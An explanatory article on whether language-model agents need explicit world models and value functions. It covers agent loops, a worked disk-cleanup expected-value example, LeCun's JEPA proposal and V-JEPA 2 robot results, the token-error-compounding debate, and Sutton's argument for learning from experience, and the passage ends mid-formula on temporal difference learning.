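# Whether language-model agents need world models and value representations to act with grounding

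## What a language-model agent is, and what it might be missing

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. On each pass, the model receives text describing a task and the events so far, and it produces more text. Some of that text is a request to use a tool, such as one that runs a command, opens a web page, or edits a file. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text for the next pass. Programmers use agents to write and repair code, and businesses use them for work such as customer support. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as typically just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

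Researchers disagree about whether this is enough. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) argue in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* that a language model may propose an action without keeping a reliable representation of the current situation, what the action requires, or what it will bring about. Some researchers conclude that agents need a part that predicts the effects of actions and a part that scores those effects. Others answer that capable models already hold both in their weights, or that an agent can get what it needs by acting, looking at the result and trying again. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because "world model", "values" and "grounding" each have several meanings.

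### How developers train the model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one, given the tokens before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label this text, since each token serves as the correct answer for the stretch that precedes it. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, to raise the sum

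Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁),

where uᵢ is the token that actually came next and the k tokens before it are the context. This objective makes no mention of truth, goals or actions. The text does, though. It includes manuals, bug reports and forum posts in which people delete the wrong folder and describe what happened afterwards, and a network that predicts such text well must have picked up some regularities about what follows what. How far those regularities amount to knowledge of the world is one of the things in dispute.

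After this stage, a network continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of instructions and answers. Models also learn to call tools during this fine-tuning, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026). Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and the model is updated to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In mathematics and programming, it can come from a program that checks whether the answer is right or the code compiles (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). One widely used algorithm samples several answers to the same problem and scores each relative to the rest.

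The same method works on tool calls. In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026) observe that predicting the next token is a different job from operating a particular piece of software. In office software, a model can fail quietly by leaving out a required field, calling a tool that does not exist, or stopping after reading a single record. The researchers built five simulated environments that imitate Jira and Confluence, two products for tracking work and sharing documents, and computed every reward from the record of tool calls, with no human judge. They note that writing such rewards by hand does not scale beyond the handful of functions they covered. The common description of these systems as next-token predictors is right about how they produce output but incomplete about their training, because after reinforcement learning the weights also reflect which outputs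 earned reward.

### The agent loop

Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools, and manages its checks and memory. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to follow a single tool call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools and their arguments, rules for which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current directory, and the user's message. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call. Here it returns a call to the shell tool, with a command that reports how full each disk is. The call is only text in an agreed format. The harness reads it and runs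 the command, and the output shows that the main disk is 98% full. The harness then appends the call and its output to the prompt and queries the model again. In agent terminology, the call is an action and the output is an observation. The model might next request the sizes of the largest folders, and then request that one be deleted.

The model's weights stay fixed during a task, and the network keeps no memory between calls. Anything the agent has learned during the task must therefore be in the prompt, which grows with every call. Models can take in only a limited number of tokens at once (the context window). When a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the full record with a shorter list of items. Other harnesses let the model write notes to an external store and read them back through tool calls.

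The loop stops when the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call. That message may include the claim that the disk now has room, but the bare loop has no step that checks this claim against the disk. Harness designers can add one, and have reason to, because Salman and colleagues list mistaking an intermediate state for a finished task among the ways agents fail.

No separate component of this loop predicts what a command will do before it runs, and none scores the result. Codex includes a tool that lets the model write and update a plan, but the plan is just more text in the prompt. If any prediction or scoring happens, it happens inside the network or in the reasoning text that many models write before they act.

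### States, policies, world models and values

The terms for what might be missing come from control theory and reinforcement learning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains them using the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard framework for acting on incomplete information. The *state* s is how things actually are, such as which files exist and which of them have copies elsewhere. An agent rarely sees the whole state. It receives observations o and takes actions a, and each action moves the environment to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The history h is the record of observations and actions so far, which for a language-model agent is roughly the prompt.

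A *policy* π(a | h, g) gives the probability of each action, given the history h and the goal g. Every language-model agent has a policy, because the model and harness together turn any prompt into a next action. It is an open question whether a world model or value representations underlie that policy.

A *state representation* is an internal encoding of how things are now. A *world model* also predicts what follows from an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines it, at its core, as a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Where the state is hidden, the model can predict the next observation instead, p(o′ | h, a). Zhu uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, and other writers apply it to video generators and simulators. *Agentic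 World Modeling* points out that, because usage is so loose, papers can report strong progress under one definition and remain incomparable under another.

The dispute about agents is mostly about world models in the narrow sense, where the prediction depends on the action. A list of every file on a disk is a good state representation, but it doesn't predict what will break if the agent deletes a folder. A network that predicts the next frame of recorded video averages over whatever the people in the footage happened to do, which limits its use for choosing actions. A world model in the narrow sense can be explicit, meaning a separate part that other software can query with a proposed action, or implicit, meaning its predictions exist only in the agent's weights or show only in its behaviour.

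A *reward* is a number that measures how good an immediate outcome is. A *value function* estimates the total reward to expect from a state or action onward. For example, the immediate reward for deleting a large folder is free space, but the action's value also accounts for the harm done if someone needs the folder next week. A *valuation layer* is a separate part of the agent that does this scoring and ranks the options. In this debate, "values" therefore means whatever ranks outcomes. Some values may be moral, such as a strong aversion to destroying other people's work, but a chess program's estimate of a position is a value in the same sense.

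Reinforcement learning has long had two kinds of methods for choosing actions. Model-based methods predict the consequences of candidate actions and use the predictions to choose one. Model-free methods learn a policy or a value function directly from experience, without separately predicting what happens next. Both can produce good behaviour, so an agent's good behaviour alone doesn't show which kind it uses.

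### Three senses of grounding

Grounding is the connection between an agent's internal symbols or representations and the things they are about. Writers use the word for at least three different connections.

Philosophers and linguists usually use "grounding" to mean reference, the connection between a word and the thing it is about. A folder name in a prompt refers to a particular folder on a particular machine, but it is not obvious what makes it refer to that folder for a system that only processes the name. This is called the symbol grounding problem. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, whom Salman and colleagues cite on this point, distinguish linguistic form from its connection to communicative intent and the external world, and argue that training on form alone does not provide that connection.

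In robotics and computer vision, grounding connects words to perception. Models that learn from images paired with text relate the word "cup" to how cups look, and Zhu describes robot models such as RT-2 that use demonstrations to link those representations to movements. An agent that works only through a command line has no such connection, because everything it observes is text.

Engineers who build agents tend to use "grounding" to mean that an agent can correct itself using the results of its actions. Anthropic considers it crucial that an agent get "ground truth" from its environment at each step, such as the result of a tool call or running code, so that it can assess its progress. If the agent wrongly assumes that a folder exists, its command returns an error, which it can take into account when choosing its next action.

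An agent can have one of these connections without the others. The command-line agent gets correction without perception. A network trained on passive video gets perceptual data but takes no actions that could be corrected. Correction also depends on the feedback the environment provides. The Unix command `rm` prints nothing when it successfully deletes a file, so an agent gets the same feedback whether it deleted temporary files or the only copy of a thesis.

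### A worked example: freeing disk space

Suppose an agent must free disk space and has two options. It can delete a large folder of old files. That has a 95% chance of a gain of 10 and a 5% chance of a loss of 400, because the folder may hold the only copy of something important. Or it can archive the folder first, which has a 90% chance of a gain of 8 and otherwise gains nothing. The expected values are:

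- Delete: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−400) = 9.5 − 20 = −10.5
- Archive first: 0.90 × 8 + 0.10 × 0 = 7.2

The percentages come from a world model, which predicts what each action leads to. They would be the same for a saboteur who wanted the files gone. The gains and losses come from a value representation and cannot be worked out from information about file systems.

Changing either the predictions or the scores can reverse the choice. With the same scores, deleting becomes the better option once the chance of loss drops below about 0.7%. Reducing the loss from 400 to 40 while keeping the same predictions raises deletion's score to 7.5, which puts it narrowly ahead. An agent that wrongly deletes the folder may therefore have underestimated the risk or undervalued the files. These faults need different fixes, but an observer who sees only the deletion cannot tell which one caused it.

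The folder either holds the only copy or it does not, and the 5% can describe the agent's uncertainty about which is true rather than chance in the machine. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) formalizes this kind of uncertainty. A *belief* b is a probability distribution over the hidden states given the history, and the expected reward of an action a under that belief is r(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a), where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. For deletion, with the two hidden states "copied elsewhere" and "only copy", the formula gives −10.5 again. It also suggests a third option, which is to check for backups first. If checking did not reduce the reward and never erred, the agent could delete the folder when a copy exists and archive it when none does, for an expected reward of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 7.2 = 9.86 (assuming that archiving works equally well in both cases). That is higher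 than the expected reward of either original option, and an agent would use a tool call to make the check.

An agent can also choose archiving without doing this arithmetic. System administrators have written "back up before you delete" many thousands of times, and a policy that has learned this advice from text will act on it. A policy trained by reinforcement learning will also choose archiving if deletions occasionally led to large penalties during training. A learned value function is a middle case. It can store −10.5 for deleting and 7.2 for archiving as averages of past results, without separately recording the 5% chance or the loss of 400.

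A change in circumstances should show whether an agent is computing or following a rule. Suppose the user mentions that the folder has a backup, so the chance of loss falls to 0.1% and the value of deleting rises to 9.59. An agent that uses *outcome-directed planning* chooses actions for their predicted results and revises its choice when the prediction changes, so it will switch to deleting, while an agent with a fixed habit will keep archiving. But switching doesn't prove that the agent is planning, because the training text also contains the advice that backed-up files are safe to remove, and the agent could be following a richer rule that covers this case.

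Researchers have begun to measure these components separately inside language-model agents. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's belief about the state from its value function and its action. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) looks for the longer-term value of each candidate action in navigation tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, and in WebShop, a simulated online store. It then intervenes on the value-related activity inside the network to test its effect on the agent's later choices. In the disk case, the worry would be that an agent deletes the folder even though its network accurately encodes the folder's state and the low expected value of deleting it.

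### Where the term "world model" comes from

The idea of a world model is older than machine learning. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and its own possible actions, and can try out alternatives on the model before acting. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term into machine learning in 1990. He used recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one time step to the next, to predict future states, and used those predictions to help train an agent.

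David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the approach in 2018 with an agent in three parts. One network compressed each video frame into a short list of numbers, another predicted the next list from the current one and the chosen action, and a small controller picked the actions. For one task, based on the video game Doom, they trained the controller using only the second network's predictions in place of the game. They then moved it to the actual game, where it still played well. Predictions alone did not rank some outcomes above others, so the controller also needed a score to improve, which in that game was how long it survived.

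### Four answers

Some researchers would build a different kind of system. Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal, the best known, centres on a predictive world model and uses a cost module to score the futures that model predicts. Language is secondary in such a design.

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, emphasises learning from reward. A reinforcement-learning agent has the goal of maximising reward and learns from the results of its own actions for as long as it runs, whereas a language model learns first from what people have written. The agent may well acquire a world model and a value function, but it learns them from experience.

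A third answer is to rely on what training already teaches, which Zhu argues might be a good deal. An agent's task can be written as one sequence, with a goal followed by alternating observations and actions. A single network trained to predict the next item can learn both a policy, by predicting actions, and a world model, by predicting observations. Internet text contains many such sequences in loose form. Zhu cautions, though, that predicting plausible sequences does not guarantee accurate predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long stretches of time.

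The remaining answer keeps the language model and adds parts to it. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) lists seven components of an agent's world model and finds most of them implicit or fragmentary in current systems. Factual knowledge is stored in the weights and is partly unreliable, what tools do is described in ordinary language, and a model of cause and effect is largely absent. As a remedy, the paper discusses moving the components outside the network, for instance by writing each tool's preconditions and effects in a formal planning language. This also gives developers something definite to inspect when an agent does badly.

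*Belief-State Engine* adds a component that tracks the belief. The paper argues that a language model acts on the raw history, even though the belief already contains everything in that history that is relevant to an optimal decision. Two prompts that report the same facts about a folder in different words should lead to the same action, but with a language model alone they may not. Salman and colleagues note that such additions require more model calls and memory, lengthen waits and introduce new ways to fail.

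## LeCun's case for planning with a world model and a cost module

Yann LeCun begins his argument in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) with how little practice people need. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system that learns by reinforcement may need thousands of trials to discover that taking a bend too fast makes the car skid. LeCun attributes the difference to what the teenager knows before the first lesson. Someone who has spent years watching things slide and tip over can predict the skid without having to try it.

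An agent that can predict the effects of its actions can compare several courses of action before taking any of them. Otherwise, it has to copy what others have done or use trial and error, which is slow and sometimes dangerous in the physical world. LeCun therefore considers prediction necessary for planning, and he thinks training machines to predict is the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades.

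He doubts that text can supply what such a machine needs. He thinks much of common sense appears in no text because people learn it by dealing with physical things. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) adds that written sources are unlikely to describe every experiment that people and animals can carry out. By about six months, infants understand that hidden objects still exist and that solid ones stay solid. At around ten months, long before they can read, they begin to understand gravity and inertia. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He calls language models useful but denies that they will lead to real intelligence.

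Infants can learn physics without text, but this doesn't show that text is insufficient for learning it. The people who wrote the text had learned physics, and they often mention examples of it such as dropped cups and icy roads. Researchers have to measure how much of that knowledge reaches a language model.

### The six modules

LeCun writes that almost all the ideas in his 2022 position paper come from earlier work. His contribution is a plan for combining them in one agent with six modules. Suppose a household robot has to put a cup in a dishwasher. The *perception* module uses camera images to estimate the current state, such as where the cup is and whether the door is open. The *actor* proposes a sequence of movements. The *world model* predicts the states this sequence would lead to, and also fills in what the camera misses, such as the far side of the cup. The *cost* module gives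 each state a number, which is higher for states that are worse for the agent. *Short-term memory* holds actual and predicted states together with their costs. The *configurator* adjusts the other five modules for the task, for instance by tuning perception to cups and setting the cost module to give a low number when the cup is in the rack.

The cost of a state s has a fixed part and a learned part:

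C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), with IC(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) and TC(s) = Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s).

IC is the intrinsic cost. Designers hard-wire its terms, and learning doesn't change them. For a robot, they might cover overheating, excessive force on a joint or a low battery, and LeCun suggests they could also include social drives, such as finding people's pain unpleasant. He wants the terms fixed so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour. A fixed cost might not make an agent safe, though, especially as the configurator can still change the weights uᵢ.

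TC is the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. In the simplest version, the critic retrieves from memory an old state s_τ and the intrinsic cost that followed some time δ later, and training reduces the squared error ‖IC(s_τ₊δ) − TC(s_τ)‖². Intrinsic cost corresponds to reward with the sign reversed, and the critic corresponds to a value function. The main difference from ordinary reinforcement learning is that LeCun's agent can compute the cost of a state it has only imagined, instead of having to act to find out what reward the environment gives.

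### Planning and reacting

To plan, the agent starts from the perceived state s[0] and a proposed sequence of actions a[0], …, a[T−1]. The world model predicts one state after another, and the cost module adds up their costs:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]), F = Σ C(s[t]) for t = 1, …, T.

The actor then looks for the sequence with the lowest total F. If actions are continuous, like the movements of an arm, it can calculate how a small change in each action would affect F and adjust all the actions to lower it. Shell commands are discrete, so the actor would have to search through alternatives. The agent carries out only the first action, or the first few, then observes the new state and plans again. Control engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's version differs in that the agent learns its world model and part of its cost.

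The earlier disk-space example fits this scheme if cost is negative value, and the actor would again archive the folder. LeCun notes that an agent could also plan for the worst case instead of the average. Such an agent would still archive the folder if the chance of loss were only 0.1%, because the worst result of deleting it would remain a loss of 400.

LeCun calls this slow procedure Mode-2, by analogy with Daniel Kahneman's deliberate "System 2" thinking. In Mode-1, the fast alternative, a policy maps the state directly to an action, a[0] = A(s[0]), without using the world model or the cost. Planning takes a lot of computation, and since the agent has only one world model, it can plan for only one task at a time. But it can train the policy to imitate the actions that planning produced, so that it can eventually perform the skill without planning.

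On this account, a language model acts only by reflex. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2023), the slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun points out that such a model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, and concludes that it does not really plan. The premise is correct, but the conclusion is weaker now that models write out long reasoning before they act, because a model that writes ten times as much text about a harder problem also does at least ten times as much computation on it. LeCun's remedy applies to dialogue systems as well as robots. He sketches a dialogue system that first searches for an abstract representation of its answer, minimising a task cost and several "guardrail" costs, and then uses a language model to turn the result into words.

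Long tasks need plans at several levels. LeCun's example is a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. A high-level model predicts coarse states, such as being at the airport and then on a plane. Each predicted state becomes the goal for the level below, down to the movements that get the traveller out of the chair. In 2022 he described hierarchical planning as largely unsolved. He called the configurator the most mysterious part of the design, because the paper does not specify how it would find the right subgoals.

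### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A language model can give a probability for every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list a probability for every possible next frame of a video. Dawid and LeCun explain that a network trained to output one frame produces a blur, because its best single guess is the average of all the frames that might have come next. Most of the detail in a frame is also irrelevant to action. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who needs to anticipate the other cars but can ignore the individual leaves on the trees.

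LeCun's answer is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns what the agent has observed, x, into a representation s_x, which is a set of numbers that can leave out irrelevant detail. Another encoder turns what comes next, y, into s_y. A predictor then tries to produce s_y from s_x, and its error is

E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)),

where D measures the distance between two representations. The extra variable z stands for whatever the past leaves open. If x shows a car approaching a fork in the road, z might be 0 for the left branch and 1 for the right, and the predictor would give a different future for each. The trees along the road need not appear in s_y at all.

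Because the encoders can leave information out, both could output the same constant for every input. The prediction error would then be zero, but the representations would be useless. Researchers call this *collapse*. One way to prevent it is to train the network to give mismatched pairs of x and y a high error, but LeCun warns that the number of pairs needed may grow exponentially with the size of the representation. He prefers to build four requirements into training. The representation s_x should carry as much information as possible about x, and s_y about y. It should be easy to predict s_y from s_x. And z should carry as little information as possible, because otherwise the predictor could copy the answer from it. VICReg enforces the first two requirements by keeping the variance of each number in a representation above a threshold, which rules out constant outputs, and by making the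 numbers as independent of one another as possible.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

The fullest test of these ideas on a robot is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Meta that included LeCun. The group trained a billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding patches of each clip and having a predictor fill in the representation of the missing patches. To prevent collapse, they computed the target representations with a second encoder, whose weights were a slowly moving average of the first one's, and did not let training adjust those targets to suit the predictions. Their predictor has no variable z, so it predicts one future rather than a range.

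At that point the model could predict how a video continues but not what an action would change. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video. Each action was the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The training data included failed attempts and had no rewards or task labels. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, is an explicit world model in the narrow sense.

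To set a task, the researchers gave the system a photograph of the desired result. The planner looked for actions that minimised

‖Pred(s, a₁, …, a_T) − s_goal‖₁,

the distance between the predicted representation and that of the photograph. It sampled candidate actions at random, kept those that came closest, sampled again around them, and repeated this several times. Then the arm made one movement and the planner started again from the new camera image.

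Assran and colleagues ran the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, attempting each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations and has no separate world model. Octo was trained on over a million recorded robot trajectories before further training, while V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor was trained on about 23,000.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
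|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These results support LeCun's claim that a machine can learn much of what it needs by watching and then need little practice. The samples are small, though, which may be why the arm did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one. Octo is also from 2024, and robots controlled by language models have improved a good deal since then.

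The researchers also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with a model that generates pixels, Nvidia's video world model Cosmos, which they trained further on the same robot data. Cosmos needed 4 minutes to choose each action. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates per round, which makes it about 150 times faster per candidate. In the laboratory where they tested both, Cosmos never picked up and placed the cup or the box, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of attempts with the cup and 50% with the box.

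The experiment leaves much of the 2022 design untested. For picking and placing, people supplied two intermediate photographs and fixed in advance how many steps the arm would spend on each, which the design assigns to the configurator. The cost measured only the distance to a goal image, with no intrinsic terms and no critic. In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems planned only one action ahead. Assran and colleagues report that predictions get worse the further ahead the model runs and that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. They also report trying several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

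### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta after about twelve years to continue this research at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). When he announced the move, he said the goal was systems that understand the physical world, have lasting memory, and can reason and plan complex sequences of actions, as Fortune (2025) reported. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

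AMI's published work is more modest. A statement of aims from the same month, available in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), repeats the argument for JEPA that, because much real-world sensor data is unpredictable, a model should learn abstract representations and ignore what it cannot predict. French Tech Journal's profile of the company also lists LeWorldModel, a JEPA that learns from pixels. In late May, researchers around LeCun released preprints that supported JEPA's choice of what to predict but found current models still brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The survey *World Models* (2026), from June, still uses V-JEPA 2 to illustrate robot planning with a JEPA. TechCrunch reported in September that world-model companies, including AMI, keep much of their work secret, as summarised in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

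In his 2023 slides, LeCun argued that guardrail costs could make planning systems safe and steerable. In an October interview, he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

### Do token errors compound?

Those slides also contain an objection to language models that has nothing to do with physics. Let e be the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

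P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that if the error rate per token, e, is 1%, the chance of a correct answer falls to a half after about 70 tokens. If e is 0.1%, it falls to a half after about 700. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is right, so the argument depends on its assumptions. Miranda names three: e is the same for every token, errors are independent, and no later token can repair an earlier mistake. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

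Errors are not spread evenly across tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an estimate that only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context or general knowledge, while grammar and the words just before them largely determine the rest. If each of these key tokens has a 1% chance of error and the others have none, a text of 1,000 tokens is correct about 40% of the time, compared with about 0.004% under the original formula with e at 1%. But if the share of key tokens stays at 9% as the text grows, the decline is still exponential, only slower. The paper avoids exponential decline by considering cases where key tokens become rarer in longer texts, and the 9% estimate doesn't establish that they do.

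Repair makes a bigger difference. In Miranda's proposed model, a system that is on track leaves it with probability e at each step, and one that is off track returns with probability r. The chance of being on track then levels off at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. With e at 0.1% and r at 1%, it settles at about 91%. Without repair, the same e would give about a 1 in 22,000 chance of still being on track after 10,000 tokens. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test and reports no measurements, so the numbers only illustrate how strongly the result depends on r.

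Agents have ways to recover from errors. If a program uses a name that it never defined, Python stops with a NameError, and the model can correct the line on its next pass. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites research on 14 language models in which NameErrors and AssertionErrors (failed checks) made up 86% of failures on a set of programming problems. Running the code against tests reveals both. The paper also re-examines the evidence most often cited for a steep decline in performance, and finds that the decline depends mainly on the structure of the task, such as how many facts a model must combine, and less on the number of tokens.

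Current agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Suppose one such run takes 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time. For LeCun's formula to hold, the per-token error rate e could be no higher than about 1 in 144,000. Models make mistakes far more often than that, so most of their mistakes must be repairable. The formula could still hold if e counted only irreparable errors, but it would then give no reason to think e is large.

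The argument remains strong for actions that cannot be undone. If an agent deletes the only copy of a thesis, it cannot recover the file by generating more tokens. If a task includes 50 irreversible steps and each has an independent 1% chance of disaster, the agent gets through all of them only about 60% of the time, however well it repairs its other mistakes. Predicting the result beforehand is very useful for such steps, but it does not remove the risk, because a world model that feeds its own predictions back into itself, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, also accumulates errors. V-JEPA 2-AC limits the effect of these errors by checking the camera image after every movement, much as a language-model agent reads the output of each command.

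### Which claims concern only physical action

LeCun's case against generating every detail is about data from cameras and other sensors. He accepts that predicting tokens works well for text, and AMI's statement calls its success with language astonishing. The argument for JEPA therefore gives little reason to replace the language model in an agent that reads and writes only text. The claim that text contains too little information is also mainly about the physical world. Programmers have documented at length what commands do to a file system, and the commands' output is already text.

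Other claims were about language models in general, and several no longer hold. In 2022 LeCun wrote that specifying a goal for such a model on the fly was "essentially impossible", and the 2023 slides listed mathematics and tool use among the things these models were not good at. Users now give agents goals in a sentence, and the models have become good at both mathematics and tool use.

LeCun's condition for planning is that some part of the agent must predict what an action will do before the agent takes it. This applies to acting on a disk as much as to acting on a dishwasher. A separate world model has practical advantages, because a planner can query it with hundreds of imagined actions and engineers can check its predictions against what happens. But a language model would also meet the condition if it already held accurate predictions in its weights and used them to choose its actions.

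## Sutton's case for goals and learning from experience

Richard Sutton does not believe that a language model's weights hold predictions of that kind. He explained why in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*. His argument runs as follows:

1. A language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas a world model predicts what will happen. People have world models, but imitating people does not give the imitator one.
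2. Surprise does not change a language model. It can give a sensible answer when asked how a user will reply, but if the user replies differently, the model makes no adjustment.
3. Predicting the next token is not a goal, because it does not alter the world. The tokens arrive whatever the network predicts.
4. Without a goal, no action is right or wrong. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true or right, so a system with no standard of rightness has nothing for its prior knowledge to be about.

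Sutton concludes that language models are the wrong starting point even for an agent that will later learn from experience. Patel disputed this during the interview and again about a week later in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*.

### Predicting people and predicting events

People wrote most of the training text, but they were often reporting events they did not control, such as experimental results in a paper or a computer's output in a pasted terminal session. A network that predicts that output well is predicting how the computer responds to commands.

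Patel concedes that developers do not specifically train language models to predict the effects of their own actions. But he objects to defining "world model" by the process that supposedly produces one rather than by what the system can do. Learning from human text does not rule out a world model in the narrow sense, so researchers have to test the models' predictions.

A language model's surprise at an observation o, such as the output of a command, can be measured as −log₂ P(o | h) bits, where P(o | h) is the probability the model gives o after history h. An output with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 carries 10. Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity. Sutton is right that after release, normally nothing uses it to update the weights, although the software could still calculate it.

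However, the model's behaviour does change during a task. Patel gave the example of a model that, while working on a mathematics problem, writes that its approach is wrong and starts again with another. The example did not persuade Sutton, but *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), published that spring, describes reinforcement learning as adapting behaviour through trial and error, and explicitly includes adaptation that happens in context, without any change to the weights. By that standard, an agent that changes its approach after an error message has learned something, though it will lose what it learned when the task ends unless the harness saves a note.

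### Goals and right answers

Sutton is also right that pretraining has no effect on the world, because the next word of a training document is the same whatever the network predicts. Patel replies that imitation is just reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, in which accurate guesses earn the reward. That doesn't answer Sutton's point, because the guesses change nothing outside the network.

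Patel has a better reply in the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. When a model writes a program and a checker runs it, the result depends on what the model wrote, and the reward makes some programs better than others. In the interview, Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof and are "in some way given that goal". He limited the concession to mathematics, which he compared to planning with known rules, whereas an agent in the empirical world has to learn what leads to what.

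Software falls somewhere in between. Python's rules are fixed and documented, but whether an update will break a particular company's payroll system is an empirical question that an agent can answer by running the update. Silver and Sutton count agents that run code and observe the result as part of the shift towards experience. They also cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

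The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the interview, accuses Sutton of using words in unusual ways and of dismissing feedback from digital systems. He calls this a form of essentialism, in which critics insist that a language model can never do something because it lacks some essential property, even when someone shows them a model doing it. This is a fair criticism of the claim that language models have no goals at all. It has less force against the narrower worry that a deployed agent usually receives no reward and has only its training and the goal in its prompt to guide it.

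Once there is a reward, a model can have prior knowledge about which outputs will earn it. Learning from reward is hard without that knowledge. A network choosing at random from 50,000 tokens would produce one particular ten-token command about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. Patel argues that this is why developers could not have trained a model to win Olympiad gold by reinforcement learning alone.

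Patel and Sutton draw different lessons from computer Go. AlphaGo learned from human games before it became superhuman, and AlphaZero, which used none, became stronger still. Patel takes AlphaGo to show that human data need not keep a system from reaching superhuman play. Sutton sees another instance of the "bitter lesson" he described in a 2019 essay, that methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning, eventually overtake methods that rely on human knowledge. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but that researchers get locked into it. This prediction about researchers does not show that a pretrained model cannot learn well from reward.

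Sutton also argues from animals, saying that nobody shows an infant which muscles to move and that squirrels learn about the world without schooling. Patel countered with Arctic seal hunting, which involves so many steps that each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the example but considers such imitation a small addition to trial and error. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy doubts that animals are a good guide. In a passage quoted by Willison, he says developers are building "ghosts" by imitating human data, because they are not running the evolutionary process that produced brains. On this view, evolution has already given a newborn squirrel a great deal of knowledge.

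### A stream of sensation, action and reward

Sutton's alternative starts from a stream of sensation, action and reward that lasts for the agent's whole life. All of the agent's knowledge, such as what will follow a given action, is about this stream, so the agent can test it against what happens next. His agent has four parts: a policy, a perception component that builds the state representation, a value function, and a transition model, which is his term for a world model.

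The agent learns its value function by *temporal difference learning*. If V(s) is the predicted future reward from state s, and the agent then receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the error in its prediction is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

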